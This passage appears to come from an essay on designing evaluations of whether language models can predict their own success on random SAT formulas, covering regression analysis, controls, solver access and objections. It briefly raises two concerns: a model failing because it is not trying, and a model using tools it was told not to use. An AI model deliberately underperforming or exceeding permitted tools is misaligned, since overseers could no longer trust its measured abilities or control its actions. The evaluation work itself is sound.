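| Size only | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ideal | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The model's predictions reflect its tendency to fail on longer formulas. This is somewhat useful, since the model could send every 60-variable formula to a solver. But its predictions don't distinguish which 60-variable formulas it is more likely to solve. The overall AUROC barely reflects this weakness, because even ideal predictions would raise it only from 0.77 to 0.82.

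With a real grid, the tester can combine the cells in one regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = a_{n,\alpha} + b f$$

Here f is the forecast, and each cell has its own constant a, which accounts for the effects of size and density. If b is positive, higher forecasts are associated with more success among formulas of the same size and density. In the invented example, b is zero.

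A correlation of zero can also arise because the formulas do not differ in difficulty. If all the 40-variable formulas were equally hard, their measured success rates over 20 attempts would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the example, real differences in difficulty raise it to 0.18. The tester should check that the variation exceeds chance before concluding that the model missed anything. Even when it does, sampling noise limits the correlation between an ideal forecaster's predictions and the measured rates, to about 0.81 in that cell. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a ceiling of this kind for each of their evaluations and drop those too noisy to support a ranking. The margin of error also depends on the number of formulas, and with 100 in a cell, it is about 0.2 either way for a correlation of zero.

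### Controls

Each control removes one way of passing without the awareness that the test is meant to detect, or of failing for an unrelated reason.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| A baseline that predicts success from n, m and prompt length | The model notices only that a formula is long or dense |
| Renamed variables and shuffled clauses | The model recognizes a familiar layout |
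| Families with equal density and different structure | The model applies a rule about density |
| Forecasts by other models | The model knows what is hard for language models in general |
| Fixed token budgets | The model ran out of room |
| Runs with and without a solver | A tool did the work |

The baseline should learn from half of the formulas and make predictions for the rest. A model that reacts to length can easily beat chance, so its forecasts should have to beat this baseline. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know (2026)* notes that lower confidence on questions that look difficult can make a model more reliable without any self-knowledge. In Ackerman's game, models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. After controls for cues such as length and topic, the correlation between a model's choice and whether it had answered correctly before never exceeded 0.3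 across 17 models and four question sets. Models also misread some cues, since nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy.

The renaming control requires many different formulas, because 15 renamed copies of one formula are not 15 independent tests. Verma's five base formulas were too few, because even if accuracy drops on all five, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625. Thirty base formulas with a few versions each would be a better use of the same budget. The model's forecasts should change between versions only if its success rate changes.

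Families of formulas with equal density, such as Verma's expanders and ladders, test whether a model's forecasts still track its results when density can't be used to predict them. These families should supplement the random formulas, not replace them, because a model could still recognize a family by its appearance.

A tester should collect other models' results as well as their forecasts. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of ability, a model's success rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the average success rates of the other models, nearly twice the correlation with its own predictions. The most useful formulas are therefore those on which models differ. *Masked by Consensus* used this approach with probes. Pairs drawn from three models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 75% of mathematics questions. On the remaining questions, a probe of a model's own activations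 predicted its success no better than a probe of another model's activations. On factual questions, a model's own activations did have an advantage. Formulas are more like mathematics than trivia, so a tester may find no self-knowledge of this kind.

Some differences in success rates are due to luck, so choosing formulas by those differences can bias the results. To avoid this, the tester can use ten of each model's attempts to choose the formulas and the other ten to score the forecasts.

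Token limits also need care. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Phi4-reasoning-plus often exceeded the output limit even on moderate-sized formulas, which left its answers cut off or unreadable. The tester should count such answers as failures under the stated budget and record them separately from abstentions. Running the test with two budgets, such as 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, also tests the model's forecasts. If the larger budget doubles the success rate and the model was told about the larger budget, its forecasts should rise.

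### How a solver moves the boundary

When a model can use a solver, its competence boundary depends on whether it can pass the formula to the solver correctly and whether the solver finishes in time. If the number of steps the solver needs doubles with every 20 extra variables, as in the earlier illustration, a formula with 800 variables takes about a trillion steps, or nearly two weeks at a million steps a second. The boundary for a model with this solver lies at hundreds of variables, far beyond the sizes at which the unaided models failed in published tests.

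A model that has to copy a formula into a solver may make copying errors at sizes the solver can still handle. A formula with 800 variables at density 4.26 contains about 10,200 literals, so a model that copies each one correctly 99.99% of the time would produce a perfect copy only 36% of the time. Supplying the formula as a file avoids these errors.

The test would be more informative with three conditions than with two: no tools, the ability to run code, and a ready-made solver. A capable model that can run code can write its own small solver, so a "no solver" condition that allows code isn't unaided. In the no-tools condition, the tester has to disable the tools, since telling the model not to use them may not be enough. The tester also has to log every tool call.

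The model's forecasts of its own success should change when tools change what it can solve. On a 75-variable formula that the model can't solve alone, the forecast should be low without tools and close to 100% with a solver. If the forecast is the same in both conditions, it reflects the formula rather than the model's chances of solving it.

The tester can also deduct points for calling the solver. If a correct answer earns 1 point and calling a reliable solver loses 0.3, the model should call it whenever its own chance of success is below 70%. This resembles Ackerman's game, with the solver as the teammate. In that game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better than the stronger of the two players would have done alone, and by less than 9 percentage points.

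### Objections

Models' training data covers the satisfiability threshold, so a model could lower its forecasts near 4.27 clauses per variable because textbooks describe those formulas as hard, without assessing any of them. The within-cell analysis is the main defence, since knowing the threshold doesn't help a model rank formulas of equal density. The tester can also check whether the model's forecasts and success rate dip at the same density. If success declines steadily as formulas get denser but forecasts dip at 4.27 and recover, the forecasts probably come from what the model learned about the threshold.

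The wording of the questions may affect the results more than anything the tester wants to measure, as Moon's "I abstain" line did. No wording is neutral, so the tester should fix several in advance, use all of them and report how much the results vary. Xia and colleagues propose a measure for this, based on how much confidence varies across equivalent prompts that lead to the same answer. If the tester wants the wording that works best, they should choose it using a separate set of formulas. Blandfort and Pawar did this, then ran the chosen settings once on questions they had held back.

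A model may also fail because it isn't trying, so a low success rate doesn't always show the limit of its ability.

The hardest objection to answer is that random formulas may not represent real work. Zhang and colleagues argue that results on SAT carry over to other constraint problems. When they translated their formulas into packing problems, models gave the same verdict on both versions about 80% of the time. This is weak support, because a model that called everything satisfiable would give matching verdicts 100% of the time. Real tasks also come with incomplete instructions, and success is often a matter of degree. A good result on random formulas would show that a model can judge its chances in one clean setting. Testers would have to run the same sessions on work such as software repairs, where tests can check the result, to see whether the models that forecast well on formulas also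 do so there.
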